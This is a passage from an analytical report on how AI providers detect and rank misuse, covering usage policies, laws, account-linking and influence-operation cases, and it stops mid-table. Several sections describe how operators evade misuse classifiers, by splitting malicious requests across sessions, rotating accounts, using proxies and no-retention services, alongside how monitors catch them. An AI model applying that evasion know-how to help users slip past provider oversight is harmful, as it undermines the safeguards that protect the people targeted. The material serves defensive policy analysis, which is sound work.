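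But a user who keeps coming back is more likely to be caught. The same user returned about two weeks later to have a status report on the campaign polished, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had happened. By Stigler's formula, if the chance of detecting one offence is p, the chance of detecting at least one of n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, the chance of being caught at least once is 40% after ten offences and 92% after fifty. The formula assumes that every attempt is equally risky, but skilled operators learn to lower p. The strongest reason to spend investigators' time on them is therefore to keep p from falling.

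### Conduct and private conversations

Facebook preferred to judge behaviour because it did not want to judge political opinions. AI providers have a further reason to judge behaviour, because people usually talk to chatbots in private. A company that can spot a campaign from how its accounts behave may not have to read what everyone writes. Reading the messages may also not show whether a use is harmful. OpenAI notes that people translate texts, modify code and build websites for both innocent and harmful purposes.

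In practice, though, providers rely heavily on content to find and understand campaigns, as OpenAI did with the Chinese status reports. Some workers in the Cambodian scam identified themselves when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

Linking accounts is also a kind of surveillance. In one case, OpenAI noted that a set of accounts was mostly active during business hours in mainland China and used VPNs, which hide a user's location. A group of Chinese dissidents might show the same pattern, and they would have better reasons than most people to hide.

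A more limited argument is that a provider can use conduct to decide whose conversations its staff open, and read the content only afterwards. If the signals are good, this protects many innocent users from human review. It makes little difference to automated scanning, because a provider that runs classifiers on every request already processes everyone's words. Conduct also helps little with a plainly dangerous request from one person, where the content is the only evidence.

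### Does exposure deter?

*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) lists exposing covert operations among the company's aims, alongside detecting and disrupting them. The case involved accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. Publicity can ruin a front organisation like this, because editors and potential recruits can look up its name. Its operators then have to build a new one and find it an audience. An individual harasser has no such organisation to lose, and publishing his name could be a far harsher punishment than a ban.

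Exposed operations often carry on. Meta publicly linked the Chinese network known as "Spamouflage" to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in August 2023, and OpenAI exposed one of its websites in May 2024. The ChatGPT user in the Takaichi case was still describing that website as part of the operation's work. In June 2026 OpenAI found an X account that used some of the same images as an operation it had exposed the previous October, although it said the overlap was not enough to prove a connection. Exposure probably matters more to a commercial contractor who needs clients than to a police force with a large budget, which may not care much about embarrassment abroad.

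Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the campaigns that never started. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance of conviction affects crime more than the severity of the punishment does. If that also holds for influence operations, takedown reports may deter operators mainly by showing that providers notice their campaigns, even if the reports cause little embarrassment.

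Publication also helps other defenders, even if it deters nobody. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025, OpenAI linked the operation to an actor it had banned the year before. This is a good reason to publish what investigators find, but a weaker reason to put organised campaigns first, since learning about a skilled individual's methods can be just as useful to other companies.

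### Ranking by severity instead

In January 2025, Meta chose to set priorities by severity instead. Its filters had been scanning for every kind of violation, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the company would "focus those filters on tackling illegal and high-severity violations", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. For less severe violations, Meta would generally wait until someone reported a post. It would also require more confidence before removing anything. The company's main reason was the number of mistakes. In December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been wrong.

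This ranking puts one person who sells illegal drugs above a coordinated group that posts petty insults, while a ranking by coordination would do the opposite. Meta also left part of the work to its users. Stigler described a similar arrangement in criminal law, where the state expects people to deal with insults and shoplifting largely by themselves, or at least to notice and report them. This works only if the victim can see who is responsible. Someone who receives an abusive message written with a chatbot can't see the chatbot account behind it, so an AI provider that relied on complaints would learn of very few minor violations.

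Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the second increase partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objected that a company which looks for fewer violations will make fewer mistakes. The share of removals that are correct is a better test, because it doesn't improve automatically when the total falls. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put this share at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. By mid-2026 the figures were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

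The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a much larger increase in abuse when it analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change (AFP, *Watchdog*, 2026). Violent threats quadrupled. Bullying and personal harassment rose from 15,700 comments to 39,900, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025.

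Both could be right. Meta measures abuse across the whole platform, so even a large increase in comments aimed at 100 people would hardly change its figures. The Honduran network hardly showed in Facebook's totals either. The before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of Meta's decision from other causes of the angrier American politics of 2025.

Giving an offence high priority doesn't guarantee good enforcement. Meta treats fraud as a high-severity violation, but on 3 December 2026 the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the European Union. It also alleged that Meta had no adequate measures to detect fake accounts created to post scam advertisements in bulk. Meta can still contest the preliminary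 finding. Even a company that ranks offences by severity may need to look at scale to find the offenders.

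## What do providers' rules and the law say about scale?

In late 2026, one person could break almost any rule in the main AI companies' usage policies with a single request. A few rules depend on numbers, most clearly OpenAI's rule on political campaigning. Legislators also use numbers, but they more often count victims, messages or customers than the people behind an offence.

### Five usage policies

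Anthropic has the most rules that mention coordination or scale. In its current policy, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, it forbids users to spread content through networks of supposedly independent websites that hide a common source. It also forbids automated messages to voters "at scale" that conceal their artificial origin, and tools for "scaled impersonation".

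Most of these clauses add little to the rules for individuals. Anthropic forbids convincing people that they are talking to a human when they are not, so a single disguised call to a voter already breaks the policy. It bans harassment and also bans coordinating the harassment of a person or group. The second ban mainly extends the policy to organisers who pick the target and direct others without writing anything abusive themselves. Numbers matter more in the rules that protect the service itself, such as the ban on opening several accounts to avoid detection.

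Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no explicit test of volume or coordination, though its ban on spam may imply one. All five companies ban spam without defining it. One unwanted message is hardly spam, so the word probably implies a volume threshold without giving a number. Google can still use patterns of conduct as evidence. Its automated systems and human reviewers look for activity and behaviour that suggest misuse, according to its help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

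xAI now publishes its rules for the Grok chatbot under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans spam, fake accounts and unauthorised access through bots, as well as websites that sell forbidden outputs. It has no rule on elections or coordinated campaigns. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers models that people can download, bans spam and fake online engagement such as fake reviews, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has similar wording. Meta asks the public to report violations by email. Its rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour applies to its social networks, and wouldn't cover someone who runs Llama at home and posts the results elsewhere.

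| Company | Bans that mention or imply coordination, volume or several accounts | Bans that one request can break |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Networks of fake outlets, disguised bulk messages to voters, coordinated harassment, several accounts used to avoid detection, spam | Child sexual abuse material, weapons, intimidation, intimate images without consent |
| OpenAI | Scaled campaign messaging, spam | Child sexual abuse material, weapons, threats, intimate images without consent |
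| Google | Spam | Child sexual abuse material, instructions for illegal goods, intimidation, intimate images without consent |
| SpaceXSI | Spam, fake accounts, access through bots | Sexualising children, weapons of mass destruction, "nudifying" real people |
| Meta (Llama) | Spam, fake engagement | Child exploitation, illegal weapons, threats |

The bans in the last column vary in breadth. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid help with conventional weapons, while SpaceXSI names only biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons. Google doesn't name weapons, but its ban on instructions for making or getting illegal goods would cover many of them.

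### OpenAI's rule on political campaigning

OpenAI's political rule differs in that it can allow a sentence in a speech but forbid the same sentence in a mass mailing. The company has changed the rule several times since 2023.

Earlier versions of OpenAI's rules banned political uses outright and gave fundraising emails as an example, according to *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a 2023 post on OpenAI's developer forum. After The New York Times asked about its rules, OpenAI specified that it prohibited "generating high volumes of campaign materials". Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told the newspaper that campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow". The 2023 policy also banned campaign chatbots and material aimed at particular demographic groups, with an exception for grassroots advocacy, according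 to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*.

The ban on high volumes set no numerical threshold. The forum user asked what "scaled use" meant for the firms that write most American fundraising emails, since one firm may work for dozens of campaigns and could produce a great deal of text even if each campaign ordered a modest amount. A provider would have to decide whether to count by campaign, firm or account, just as Facebook had to decide whether a few thousand fake accounts were many.

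The rule was also hard to enforce. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reported that OpenAI was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text that seemed related to elections or lobbying. A Washington Post investigation, reported by Engadget, found that ChatGPT could still easily be led into breaking the political rules. A chatbot can refuse a forbidden subject based on a single request, but a single request for a campaign message doesn't show whether the user will ask for many more.

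OpenAI's next wording dropped the phrase about high volumes and kept the ban on material personalised for, or targeted at, specific demographic groups. Its enforcement messages still mentioned scale. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) reproduces a warning in which OpenAI told researchers who were generating political speeches that it restricted the use of its "scaled services" for political campaigning or lobbying, and gave them three days to stop. "Scaled" here describes the service, probably the API, rather than the size of any campaign. The researchers were studying political speech, and OpenAI could send the warning without finding that they were trying to persuade voters.

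Since October 2025, OpenAI's main policy has banned "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities", with no mention of volume. Demobilisation means discouraging people from voting. The version of the policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 keeps this wording, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists no change to it.

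OpenAI's volume test is now on a help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which defines political campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The restrictions apply to everyone, including people with no connection to a campaign. Campaign staff may use OpenAI's tools to draft a speech that a person will deliver, brainstorm slogans and analyse polls, but not to automate outreach, run a chatbot that talks to voters or work out which voter should get which message. OpenAI forbids individualised messages even if a person checks each one before it goes out.

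In 2023 OpenAI's rule depended largely on how much text a campaign produced, while the company now asks how the text will reach voters. It tells campaigns to consider whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts scaled messages or automates their distribution. OpenAI still sets no numerical threshold, and it is unclear exactly which uses are forbidden. Its examples of forbidden uses include the "creation" of campaign emails and social media posts. Read literally, that covers a volunteer who asks for one email to her neighbours, but OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) allows campaigns to use its tools for "everyday writing".

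OpenAI says the restrictions are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That reason applies equally to honest and deceptive campaigning, which may be why the company bans both at scale.

Anthropic, by contrast, has narrowed its election rules. An older version, reproduced in *SAFER* (2025), forbade users to promote a particular candidate, party or issue, even in a single message. The present policy has no such ban and concentrates on deception. If a candidate for mayor used AI to write 50,000 truthful emails and disclosed this in them, OpenAI's rules would forbid that use of its models, but Anthropic's election rules apparently would not. Both companies would forbid inventing even one quotation from the candidate's opponent. In 2024 Klyman found that nine startups, including these two, explicitly banned political content, while Amazon, Google and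 Meta did not.

### Ten test prompts

Researchers have trouble applying the rule too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 prompts that an earlier study had written to break providers' policies, ten in each of 16 categories. The earlier study reported that attacks in its "Political Activities" category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition.

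Chouldechova and her co-authors compared the ten political prompts with the policy that OpenAI probably had in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for only one prompt, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Seven prompts were borderline, and complying with the other two would not be a violation. Many of the ten asked whether the model "can" do something, so a plain "yes" would count as a successful attack even if the model produced nothing else. One borderline prompt about material for various demographic groups didn't say that the campaign was political.

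These are one team's judgements, and some of them would change under OpenAI's current wording. The team called a request for talking points for a speech borderline, but OpenAI now expressly allows people to prepare talking points that a person will deliver. The team called a request for a high volume of social media posts promoting a campaign clearly not a violation, partly because the model asked for details instead of writing the posts. Writing them would now break OpenAI's rules.

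The high success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often models helped with forbidden campaigning. A volume rule is also hard to test with single prompts, because the test would need a series of requests and a decision about how many are too many.

### Statutes that count

Laws can define scale with specific numbers. The American CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 makes it a crime to send bulk commercial email while hiding where it comes from, for example by registering accounts under false identities. Bulk means more than 100 messages in a day, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year. The maximum prison term usually rises from one year to three if the offense meets any of several criteria, including more than 2,500 messages in a day, at least 20 falsely registered accounts, at least $5,000 in losses within a year, or the offender leading at least three other people.

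The law is unusually precise, and it treats volume, accounts, losses and accomplices as alternative grounds for a longer sentence, so someone working alone can get one by sending enough messages. It covers only commercial email, however, so it doesn't apply to an influence operation that posts political comments.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold by the amount of harm. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits certain crimes without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its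 developer's or user's control.

A lone user can cause such an incident, because the definition doesn't mention how many people are behind it. One man who injures 60 people with a nerve agent he made with a model's help would meet the threshold, while a gang that poisons 40 would not. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up slowly. A thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each would total twice the financial threshold, but none of them would count. This is a sensible way to single out disasters, but a provider that took its enforcement priorities from SB 53 would miss most fraud and nearly all abuse of individuals. The statute doesn't require providers to set their priorities this way, and it doesn't permit harm below its thresholds.

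The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 deals with coordinated manipulation more directly, though it doesn't define it as an offence. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic" risks, including risks to elections, and take reasonable measures against them. They must consider how "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service" affects those risks. The act's recitals give fake accounts and bots as examples. When choosing measures, they must weigh how severe and how probable each risk is. These duties apply to an AI chatbot only to the extent that it operates as a platform or search engine.

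The same act contains a rule about individual users that resembles the one-factor version of the proposal. Online platforms must warn and then suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. In judging whether someone has done so, a platform has to consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the person posted, how grave the misuse and its consequences are and, where possible, the person's intention.

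### Statutes that need only one victim

Other laws apply to even a single victim or image. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. The crime doesn't require an accomplice or a minimum audience. Sites and apps that mainly host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

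Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, trace the earlier regulation of AI-generated media to deepfakes that badly damaged individuals' mental health and reputations. They report that MrDeepFakes, the largest site for AI-generated pornography, shut down in May 2025, after the act passed, because it had lost a critical service provider.

The act makes it a crime to publish such an image or threaten to, but not to generate one and keep it. AI companies that ban these images go further, because their rules prohibit making one even if the person never shares it.

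American law on child sexual abuse material is stricter about single cases. An online service provider that learns of an apparent offence must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible, even if it involves one image and one user. The law doesn't require providers to search for such material. The provider's size affects only the penalty for knowingly and wilfully failing to report. For a first failure, the fine is up to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users and up to $600,000 for those with fewer.

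The Digital Services Act similarly requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to tell the authorities, even if only one person is in danger.

### Which versions of the proposal do the rules permit?

The strict threshold version, in which a model refuses only organised or large-scale users, contradicts all five usage policies. Each company bans some requests no matter who makes them, so a model that helped a lone user make a chemical weapon would be helping to break its provider's rules.

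The milder threshold version, in which only warnings, bans and referrals depend on scale, is harder to rule out. The companies reserve the right to penalise violations but seldom promise to do so. Anthropic writes that it "may" warn, limit or suspend a user, and OpenAI's criteria for choosing a penalty leave it plenty of discretion. A company could therefore decide not to ban people for isolated insults or single fake reviews. It couldn't lawfully apply the same threshold to child abuse material, and a company covered by the European act couldn't lawfully ignore a threat to one person's life.

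The allocation version is compatible with nearly all of these rules, as long as the provider first does what the law requires. A company with one reviewer can't put off a valid 48-hour removal request until it finishes investigating a propaganda network. After meeting such duties, it can spend the rest of its investigators' time on campaigns.

The one-factor version fits best, and the European act nearly requires it for frequent posters of illegal content. But the duties to individuals cover only some harms. If an adult uses a private chatbot to write cruel messages to a former partner, and the messages involve no threat to her safety or intimate image, none of the statutes above obliges the provider to find him. Although his request breaks the usage policy, the provider may give it the lowest priority.

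## How do providers detect that accounts are working together?

To enforce a rule about coordination, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together from their requests, payment details and internet connections. Investigators usually start from one request or account, then widen the search to other accounts and the rest of the internet.

### One request, then one account

Classifiers check individual requests and replies as they pass through the system. Some read the text, but in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one that reads the model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In a test on hacking, with the alarm set to go off in at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The detector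 slowed the model's output by only 0.6% when it ran on an extra processor, so a provider could run it all the time.

Operators can get past a classifier like this by splitting up the work, as the Korean-speaking users in OpenAI's report did. Anthropic describes an Iranian actor who did the same while developing malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but the company's safeguards worked less consistently when the work was split across smaller sessions.

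Looking at one account over time can show how separate requests fit together. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for users who keep submitting slightly altered versions of a refused request, and for sudden changes of purpose within a session, such as a move from ordinary questions to requests for sensitive data.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could log and penalize misuse. Classifiers block and log each harmful request. If a user keeps making suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends the account, then warns the user, and then bans the account. If the logged incidents are bad enough, a human reviews them and reports the user to the authorities. The design addresses a "lone wolf" with little expertise and less than $30,000. The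 developer doesn't need to link accounts to stop this person, and instead relies on identity checks that make it hard to open another account.

A single blocked request can also lead investigators to a large group. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The application mentioned a military research institute, so investigators looked further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

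### Linking accounts to each other

The best-documented examples of linking accounts come from distillation, which means training one AI model on another model's answers. Distillation is legitimate, but some companies use fake accounts to harvest answers from a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives an example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar, but the prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

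Providers also compare how accounts pay and when they are active. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) quotes a provider that noticed "identical patterns, shared payment methods, and coordinated timing" in one campaign. The provider concluded that someone was spreading requests over many accounts to get more answers and avoid detection. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and in one case a single network of proxies (intermediary servers that hide where traffic comes from) ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

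The same paper explains why providers can't rely only on what accounts ask. One test based on those requests was right about 94–100% of the accounts it flagged, but it flagged only 12–31% of the accounts in a campaign, because the rest had asked nothing that revealed their involvement. To find those accounts, a provider has to look for traces of the software that distributes the requests among them. These traces don't depend on what the requests contain. That software also has innocent users, such as people who run open-source chat programs and ask for a feature that switches between their access keys so that they don't hit usage limits.

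Operators of influence campaigns often reuse their instructions, which leaves a different kind of trace. Anthropic found files of political doctrine that operators had copied almost word for word into hundreds of sessions. A provider can use such habits as a signature to recognise the same operator under a new account. Anthropic's research tool Clio also looks for patterns across many conversations. According to *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use*, the tool helped the company find and ban a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines.

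*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) found that a monitor comparing sessions across accounts caught split-up attacks about 30% earlier than one judging each session alone. This advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, so early detection is harder in a large service.

Operators who know about these methods spread their work over more accounts, change their wording and hide their location. Some also use services that promise not to keep the content of requests, as the chikungunya platform did. The provider can still block a request as it arrives, but it has no earlier conversations to compare it with. Anthropic argues that it needs to retain some data to identify misuse in dangerous areas of biology. That is probably true, but it also means keeping many innocent researchers' conversations.

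### Evidence from outside the provider

AI providers and social networks see different parts of an influence operation. A provider sees people plan a campaign, choose its targets and write the material, sometimes before they have published anything. It may also see them explain what they are trying to hide. One Kenyan user told Claude to make batches of 50 political posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people, which is better evidence of deception than a social network usually gets. But Anthropic says its visibility ends once an operation goes live, while a social network can see who posts the material and who reads it.

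Investigators follow an operation further through open-source research, the study of public material such as websites, company records and archived posts. Anthropic matched one Claude reply word for word with a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state-media outlet. In another case, Iranian operators hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation, and investigators checked those details against public sources. Published cases probably overrepresent operators who make such mistakes, because careful ones are more likely to escape notice.

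Providers get tips from other companies and from researchers. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's warning about repeat offenders on its own service led Anthropic to the Kenyan user. In both cases Anthropic found an account used by one person, so searching Anthropic's service for linked accounts might have found nothing. Anthropic credits its own detection or investigations for finding the other seven influence operations in its September 2026 report.

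Providers get more outside help in detecting organised misuse than individual misuse. Journalists and rival companies already look for state propaganda and can recognise the same campaign in several places. Nobody is likely to report a man who uses a chatbot to harass his former partner, because even she can't see his account.

### How researchers measure coordination

Academic researchers can't see payment details or private prompts, so they infer coordination from public behavior. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviews 125 studies, most of which use a similar method. Researchers choose a set of users and link any two who do the same thing at about the same time, even if they don't follow or talk to each other. They then remove the weak links and look for tightly connected groups.

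One method compared in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) links people who use the same hashtag within five minutes. If Anna uses a hashtag twice in that time and Boris uses it three times, their link gets a weight of two, the smaller number. Two people who happen to comment on the same football match will therefore get a weaker link than a pair who use the same hashtags within minutes of each other every day, across many subjects.

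Which accounts get linked depends heavily on the length of the time window. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, studied 14 known influence campaigns, linking accounts that reposted the same post within windows from ten seconds to a day. With very short windows, groups made up mostly of campaign accounts included few other people, but in some campaigns such groups almost never appeared because the accounts didn't act so closely together in time. Longer windows found more of the slow campaigns but increasingly mixed in ordinary users who had reposted the same popular material. Requiring several matching actions involves a similar trade-off, according to Mannocci and colleagues. Two people are less likely to use the same set of hashtags by chance, but the stricter test misses looser cooperation.

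Measurements support Douek's point that coordination is a matter of degree. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) finds that every online community is coordinated to some extent. The most coordinated communities in that election were small groups of activists and political antagonists, rather than supporters of the main parties. The researchers scored each group by raising the cut-off for coordination step by step and observing which groups stayed together. The score measures how closely people act together, not whether they cause harm. For example, Mannocci and colleagues point out that protesters during the Arab Spring coordinated under false identities to avoid government surveillance.

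An AI provider could use a similar method by linking accounts that send nearly the same prompt within minutes of each other. But people often copy prompts from newsletters, courses and colleagues. Mannocci and colleagues say the field still lacks a well-defined baseline for how much similarity to expect without coordination, and a provider would need one for its own users. Unlike academics, a provider can also compare the pattern with payment and connection records.

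### A case with seventy newsrooms

Of the threat actors Anthropic has identified, GTG-54002 best shows how several weak clues can together reveal coordination. The operator used Claude to write and rewrite political news for about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms on six continents. About 70 X accounts matched the sites, and more than 250 others commented on the sites' stories.

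Anthropic was already investigating influence operations in the region. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, each with its tone adjusted for a different audience. This looked like coordination, but Rogers found that large media organisations can produce the same patterns.

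The investigators then found that all the sites ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment (roughly, one installation serving every site), which connected them to one operator account. Someone had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. These clues are stronger, but they also have an innocent explanation, since a web agency may build and host sites for dozens of clients.

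The content was stronger evidence. The articles were credited to journalists who did not exist. The operator rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different countries and added political angles to stories that had none. Most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025, about when the sites appeared, and many had AI-generated profile photos. Every prompt to Claude specified the same format, with exact character limits and three or four internal links per article.

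Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. It thinks one or more clients with an interest in the conflict may have paid for some of the material, but it couldn't confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government directed the network. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, though most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The report covers only a network that Anthropic caught, so it can't show how often the same clues would point to an innocent publisher.

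The whole network led back to a single Claude account, like the Chinese operation that OpenAI uncovered through one ChatGPT account. A provider that measured coordination by counting its own accounts would have ranked the network as least coordinated.

### Why the number of accounts misleads

Three other cases in Anthropic's report show how the number of accounts can differ from the number of people behind them.

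Anthropic found that one man in the rural district of Gaibandha, Bangladesh, was rotating through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. The accounts could easily have looked like a team's. His program, "fake_news_3.py", requested invented news in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 picture descriptions. He produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, so the program ran at least a hundred times, or three or four times per account on average. The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, but Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid him.

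Anthropic used behavior to link accounts run by supporters of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition movement in exile. The accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, so a provider that only compared connections would have missed the link. But the users worked on a shared AI agent platform called "Viktor", used the same methods and mentioned a committee that approved their work. At least four of them worked for the movement's official media. The operation also used Claude to imitate a real activist on Telegram and talk to his contacts, who apparently didn't know they weren't talking to him. Anthropic thinks someone was probably assigning the work centrally but couldn't verify how much control there was.

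A reseller can serve many people through one account. Anthropic found an account that sent Claude tens of thousands of messages within days, and traced the operator's logins to proxies shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. The account looked like it belonged to one very busy user but served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used it for about an hour to draft a grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, escape the immune system. If Anthropic had treated the account's history as one person's, it would have attributed everyone's requests to each customer.

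| Case | Accounts on Claude | Who was behind them |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-54002 | One | An advertising agency, possibly with several clients |
| Bangladesh | 29 | One man |
| MEK | Several, with no shared infrastructure | At least four staff of the movement's media |
| Reseller | One | More than a dozen unrelated customers |

Shared connections can also mislead providers. The Chinese company Alibaba used two large pools of fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, and Anthropic found that some of those accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that treated every user of a proxy network as one group would have mistaken three rival companies for one. Stolen access keys cause a related problem, because the account belongs to a victim. One hacker used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and banning that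 account would also have cut off the company's own staff.

If a company ranks cases by size before anyone has investigated who controls the accounts, it is therefore mostly ranking them by account numbers.

### How much does a second signal help?

Linking accounts also helps with false alarms. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are real offenders. Its detector catches 95% of the offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. This is a good detector, and the false-alarm rate is close to what *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers* reports for classifiers that catch distillation accounts, which is below 0.1%. It would flag 950 offenders and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be right:

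950 ÷ (950 + 99,999) ≈ 0.9%

Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the reasoning to tools that label people as high risk for violence. The problem is easy to overlook in laboratory tests because, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns, benchmarks contain a far larger share of misuse than real traffic does. On a test set of 1,000 offenders and 1,000 innocent people, the same detector would be right about 950 of the 951 people it flagged.

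Now suppose the provider acts only when two signals agree, each as good as the first and independent of it. The chance that both wrongly flag the same innocent person is 0.1% of 0.1%, or one in a million, which leaves about 100 false alarms. Both signals catch 95% of 95% of the offenders, or about 902:

902 ÷ (902 + 100) ≈ 90%

With the second signal, the provider misses about 48 offenders it would otherwise have caught, but it has about 1,000 cases to review instead of 101,000. At fifteen minutes each, that is about 250 hours of work instead of 25,000.

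The improvement depends on the signals being independent, meaning that an innocent person who sets off one is no more likely than anyone else to set off the other. In practice, one innocent cause often sets off both. For example, if a teacher gives thirty students the same prompt to try in class, they send nearly identical requests within a few minutes from the same school network. A provider might count the matches in wording, timing and connection as three signals, but all three have the same explanation.

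The next table repeats the calculation for different degrees of overlap. It still assumes that the two signals together catch about 902 offenders.

| Chance that the second signal also flags an innocent person whom the first has flagged | Innocent people flagged by both | Share of double flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | About 100 | 90% |
| 1% | About 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | About 10,000 | 8% |
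| 100% | About 100,000 | Under 1% |

If the second signal also flags even one in ten of the people the first wrongly flags, more than nine in ten of the double flags are wrong. A provider therefore learns more from a second signal that has a different likely cause. In the LKM case, shared hosting and a burst of domain registrations could both have come from one web agency with many honest clients, so the two together were little better evidence than either alone. The invented journalists were better evidence, because an honest client has no obvious reason to need them.

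*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that requiring more signals to match cuts false alarms very quickly, but past a certain point it also excludes real targets. A provider that required five independent signals, each of which catches 95% of offenders, would catch only 77% of them.

A provider therefore has a practical reason to be more confident about groups than about individuals. Among fifty accounts, it has many chances to find a shared payment card, template or mistake. When one person makes one harmful request from a single account, the provider has no other accounts to compare, so the second signal has to come from that person's earlier requests or from a human who reads the conversation.

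## How much do organised influence campaigns achieve?

A provider that puts organised campaigns first presumably expects them to do more harm than individuals do. Most published evidence suggests that influence operations reach small audiences. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Breakout Scale to describe reach. The researcher Ben Nimmo introduced the scale in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. He now leads threat investigations at OpenAI, so he works on some of the cases that companies rate with it.

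### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo explained the scale again, with more examples, in a collection of essays by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). To apply it, an investigator asks how many platforms carry an operation's content and how many communities see it. Platforms include newspapers, broadcasters and celebrities as well as social media. A community is a group of like-minded people who get news or other content from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper.

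| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
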